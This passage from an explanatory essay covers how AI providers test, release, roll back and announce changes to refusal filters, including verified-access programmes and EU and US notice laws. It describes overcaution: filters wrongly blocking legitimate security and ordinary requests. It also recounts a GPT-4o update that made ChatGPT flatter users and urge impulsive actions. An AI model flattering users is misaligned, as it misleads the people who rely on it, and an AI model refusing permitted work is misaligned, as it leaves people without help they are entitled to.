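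Silent runs work best for filters. To test a retrained model this way, the provider must generate a second answer to each sampled request, and it can't see how the user would have responded to it. A silent run also can't include requests that people will make only after a rule is loosened, which is the problem Twitch ran into.

The right size for the small release depends on how much traffic the provider has. Suppose the old filter wrongly blocks 1 per cent of ordinary requests and staff want to notice if the new one blocks 2 per cent. By the formula used earlier for auditors, they need:

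n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98] ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,300

The provider gets 9,000 ordinary requests a day, so a release to 1 per cent of accounts would take almost 26 days to produce about 2,300 requests. A release to a quarter of accounts would take about a day. A company with ten million requests a day could start with one account in a thousand.

Staff should assign accounts, not individual requests, to the new filter. Otherwise a seller who is refused could resend the request and would probably get the old filter. During the staged release, while a quarter of accounts are on the new filter, sellers still get about 150 of the 200 fake posts a day, and staff should include that harm in the delay formula.

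Staff can find wrongful blocks fairly easily by reading a sample of what the filter blocked, but missed harms are much harder to find. At the rate Anthropic found for election violations, about 2 in 100,000 conversations, reviewers who read 1,000 random conversations would have about a 2 per cent chance of seeing a violation. Reviewers should instead read answers that scored just below the filter's threshold, and send test requests that the policy forbids through the live system.

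Frequent checks can cause false alarms. If staff check each hour's data separately and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, they have a 71 per cent chance of at least one in a day (1 − 0.95²⁴). Lowering the hourly chance to 0.2 per cent brings the daily chance down to about 5 per cent. The rule about severe misses doesn't need this adjustment, because one confirmed case triggers it.

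A rollback isn't always safe. If a new filter against sexualised pictures of real people fails, restoring the old version brings the pictures back. For harms like that, the provider needs a stricter setting it has already tested, such as one that turns off image editing. Staff should practise the switch before the release so that they don't discover during an incident that it takes a day.

The published notice should give the date, the models and sales channels affected, and a few examples of requests the model will now answer and requests it will refuse. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats". Dead ends could include refusals, but without examples a developer can't tell which requests to test again.

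### Two withdrawals at OpenAI

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o passed most of its tests but made ChatGPT sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. A provider takes the same risk if it tests twelve refusal changes one at a time and then releases them together.

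OpenAI had several kinds of evidence before the release:

| Check | Result | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | They weren't broad or deep enough to detect sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users | The people at risk were ordinary users |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model | People may enjoy being agreed with |
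| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the Model Spec discourages it, but no pre-release test checked for it. The model's metrics were good, but experts were uneasy about it. OpenAI relied on the metrics and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

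OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the damage, then began restoring the old model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Changing the system prompt first was sensible because it was the fastest fix. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even a three-day mistake could reach many of them.

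The user trial is the most relevant part for refusals. People who want fake posts will like a filter that lets those posts through, so their approval isn't evidence that the filter works. A provider can use user ratings to help find wrongful blocks, but should never count them as evidence about missed harms.

OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the evidence is only qualitative, to try an opt-in test phase, and to announce even subtle updates. The first promise needs a rule for how much concern is enough to hold up a release. For example, if two of ten testers independently report the same concern, the rule could require staff to write and run a test for it before release. This would delay some good updates by a few days, but staff would no longer automatically favour precise numbers over vague warnings.

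The o4-mini snapshot that OpenAI withdrew within a week in June 2025 is a simpler case, because the company was already monitoring content flags. OpenAI's note doesn't establish whether the flagged answers were harmful. If the update made answers longer, the extra text alone may have led to more flags. Withdrawing the snapshot was still right, because users lost only an adjustment to answer length while staff investigated.

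Monitoring can only reveal changes in quantities that are being tracked. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time on its two quicker settings, and accidentally reduced it on the "Extended" setting too. It restored the Extended setting on 4 February, 25 days later. The fix itself was probably easy, so most of the delay must have come from noticing the mistake or deciding to correct it.

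### Sparing verified users

Even a carefully tested security filter will block some professionals. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems and report the weaknesses, needs much of the same help as a criminal. An access programme for such professionals lets the provider tighten refusals for the public without stopping their work.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had one level of access until October 2026, when the company divided it into three. OpenAI introduced Blue and Red, the two tiers of its equivalent program, Daybreak, on 7 August.

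| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | None |
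| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work, including malware analysis and incident response | None given |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | None given |

Anthropic's usage policy still applies in every tier. The company also prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it fails), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious intent. Approval loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a verified tester is subject to the same biology filter as everyone else.

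Both companies limit approval mainly to an organisation's own security work. A firm that wants to use Claude for its clients needs a second approval from Anthropic, which takes about a week. Products that let customers prompt the model directly aren't eligible yet. OpenAI forbids resale and any use of Daybreak in customer-facing products, and points such firms to a separate partner programme. Daybreak Blue leaves the standard safeguards in place on several of OpenAI's newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra.

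After a company is approved, an administrator on most business products still has to assign the looser safeguards to particular staff or projects. This keeps the company's ordinary traffic under the ordinary filter, but it can also cause a regression. With earlier models, requests that didn't name a Daybreak tier got the highest one available. From GPT-6.1 Terra onwards, they get standard refusals, so a tester who upgrades without changing the code will see the model decline work it used to accept.

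A provider should open applications for access at least one full review period before it tightens a filter, so that qualified users can be approved before the switch. Suppose a silent run suggests that a stricter filter would block 1,000 legitimate security requests a day, 700 of them from people who would qualify for access. If those people are approved before the switch, 300 wrongful blocks a day remain. If applications open on the day of the switch and review takes two days, qualified users face another 1,400 wrongful blocks while they wait. If review takes two weeks, they face 9,800.

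Even a quick review may be too slow. A hospital that discovers a break-in at night can't wait two days for help with the malware. When an organisation applies for a higher tier, Anthropic reduces the problem by giving it any lower tier it qualifies for in the meantime. A provider could go further and offer a few days of provisional access, with closer monitoring, to any organisation it has already identified.

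The privacy objection is harder to answer. Individual applicants to Anthropic need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic also keeps members' data, with some exemptions, to look for misuse. A tester's conversations can contain weaknesses that a client hasn't fixed, which makes the stored data valuable to a thief. Researchers who use a pseudonym for their own safety may not be able to apply.

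Some monitoring is still reasonable, because an ID check can't show what a person will do after approval. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its identity and use-case checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, which would reduce the risk while monitoring continues.

Access is also unequal. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation can join Anthropic's Red Team tier only if it registered at least a year ago, employs two certified testers and can document recent work, so a talented tester with a new business doesn't qualify. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier together with the US government, so a European grid operator that wants to test its own network needs a foreign government to help review its application.

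OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key. According to OpenAI's support page, Daybreak isn't available in every region, and support staff can't override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. The company also removed access from some individual Blue users because of an error in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but didn't guarantee they would regain access.

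OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers subsidies to critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and maintainers of open-source software. Subsidies can reduce the price, but they don't remove regional restrictions or paperwork. If a company removes someone's access by mistake, it should restore that access automatically once it has corrected the mistake.

An access programme justifies a strict public filter only if the people the filter would block can actually join. The provider can check this during the silent run. For example, it could postpone a non-urgent change until at least 80 per cent of the legitimate requests the change would block come from accounts that already have access.

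### What the law requires

Four laws set notice rules that could affect an AI provider, but most apply to changes in a document rather than a filter.

| Law | What triggers it | Notice | Who it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 14 | A significant change to the terms | Users must learn of it; no minimum period | Online platforms and search engines; uncertain for ordinary chatbots |
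| EU platform-to-business regulation, Article 3 | A change to business users' terms | At least 15 days in advance | Marketplaces and app stores; not ordinary API sales |
| EU Directive 2019/770, Article 19 | A change to a digital service supplied over time | Clear information, and advance notice if the harm to the consumer is more than minor | Consumer chatbots; not developers |
| California's SB 53 | A material change to a published safety framework | Up to 30 days afterwards | Large developers of the most powerful models |

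The Digital Services Act covers intermediary services, such as those that store and spread what their users provide. An ordinary chatbot doesn't fit that description well, because its answers come from the model. The Act fits better when a chatbot works as a search engine or is part of a social network, as Grok is on X. Even then, the duty to inform users under Article 14 concerns the terms. If X made Grok stricter without changing its terms, that article wouldn't by itself require an announcement.

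The platform-to-business regulation sets the clearest deadline, a minimum of 15 days' notice. According to the text on EU Monitor, the notice period must also be "reasonable and proportionate" to the change and its consequences for the business. But the regulation protects businesses that reach consumers through an intermediary, such as a shop on an online marketplace. A developer who buys access to a model and builds an app with it is an ordinary customer rather than such a business, though a store where developers sell their apps to a chatbot's users could fall under the regulation.

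The European Commission has proposed repealing this regulation as part of its Digital Omnibus package. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* gives the Commission's reason, that the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act have superseded it. Those acts don't fully replace the regulation's notice rule, since Article 14 of the Digital Services Act has no 15-day minimum.

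Several member states objected to a full repeal. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, describes a compromise that keeps Article 3 in force indefinitely. The rules on suspending businesses and handling their complaints would end after 2032. After a meeting in May, the Council kept this compromise and added a review every three years.

The Council of the EU agreed its position on the package's data, privacy and cyber reporting rules on 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). Four days later the European Parliament still had no position, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Until both institutions agree on a final text, the existing regulation and its 15-day rule still apply.

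Directive 2019/770 comes closest to covering a change in refusals, because it applies to the service itself. A company may change a digital service beyond what is needed to keep it in line with the contract only if the contract allows this and gives a valid reason. The company must explain the change clearly and can't charge the consumer extra for it. If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must give reasonable advance notice, and the consumer can generally cancel within 30 days. The right to cancel doesn't apply if the consumer can keep the unchanged version at no extra cost and that version still meets the contract.

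Suppose a novelist in Lyon subscribes to a chatbot that helps her write explicit scenes, and the provider then bans such scenes. The loss to her is probably more than minor, so she should get advance notice and a chance to cancel. A slightly stricter filter on virology questions would be minor for her, though perhaps not for a biology student. The directive doesn't specify how many days' notice is reasonable, and it gives no rights to a company that uses the same model for its business.

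EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes a proposal that the European Commission published on 11 November. It would add nearly twenty obligations on digital fairness and replace the EU directive on unfair commercial practices. An accompanying proposal would amend the directives on consumer rights and electronic privacy. Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, so neither proposal changes a provider's duties now.

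California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Because this notice can come after the change, it is useful to researchers and regulators but doesn't help people who build products on the model prepare. The law doesn't cover a usage policy change such as a ban on fake reviews. Weakening a filter against biological weapons would require notice only if the developer also changed its framework.

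### Plans that a regulator approves in advance

Medical regulators have had to deal with software that changes after they approve it. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before significantly changing a medical device. That would make regularly retraining a medical AI system very slow, so in December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device.

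FDA guidance divides such a plan into three parts. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, sets out how it will develop, test and install them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a system that detects strokes on brain scans could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and state how many strokes the new version must detect. If the new version passes, the maker can install it without another application. Using the system to find tumours would need a new review because it is a new purpose.

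An AI provider could publish a similar plan for its filters. It might announce that the threshold of its biology classifier can move between 0.6 and 0.8 without individual notice, as long as the classifier blocks less than 1 per cent of a fixed set of harmless requests. If the provider also offered a test mode at 0.6, developers could check that their products would still work at the strictest setting. They would get most of the benefit of notice, and the provider could still respond within minutes.

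The comparison has limits. FDA staff examine a manufacturer's plan before the device goes on sale, while an AI provider would be approving its own. A stroke detector also has one stated purpose, so its maker can list most of the changes it will need, which nobody can do for a general chatbot. Such a plan would work for routine adjustments to a known filter, but not for a ban on something the provider hadn't foreseen.

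### Emergency changes

Sometimes a provider has to act before it can finish the tests or give notice. The platform-to-business regulation lets a company skip the notice period when a legal duty leaves it no time, or when it faces an unforeseen and imminent danger from fraud, malware, data breaches or similar threats. A provider's own emergency procedure should be just as narrow, or staff will use it to avoid ordinary testing.

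The safety lead on duty should be able to order a block alone, because waiting for a meeting could do more harm than a mistaken block. A senior colleague from another team should then confirm or cancel the order within 24 hours. This power should cover only new blocks and a return to a setting that staff have already tested. New permissions and instructions should need a second person's approval first, because an employee edited Grok's system prompt without that check in February 2025.

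The provider should tell users and developers about an emergency block within a day. The notice can leave out the attack that prompted the block, but it should say when the block started, which products and kinds of request it affects, and how to report mistakes. If a government ordered the change, the provider should say so unless the law forbids it. Within 30 days, the provider should publish how many requests the filter blocked and what share of a reviewed sample of them was harmless.

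Emergency measures tend to outlast emergencies, so many laws give them an end date. Under US workplace safety law, the government can impose an emergency standard at once when workers face grave danger, but it is supposed to adopt a permanent standard within six months. An end date is weaker if renewal is easy. A US national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades.

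Renewing an emergency filter should require new evidence, and someone other than the person who ordered the filter should decide. The filter could last 14 days and be renewed once for 30 days, after which it would have to pass the ordinary tests. Before renewing it, staff would read a sample of 100 blocked requests. For a filter against fake reviews, the provider might require at least half of the blocks to be correct. For a filter against biological weapons, one correct block in a thousand could be enough, so staff could learn little from a sample of 100 about whether to keep it, though the sample would still help them reduce wrongful blocks.

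If everybody forgets the review deadline, the filter against fake reviews should also switch off automatically, but the one against biological weapons should stay on and the missed review should go to the provider's board.
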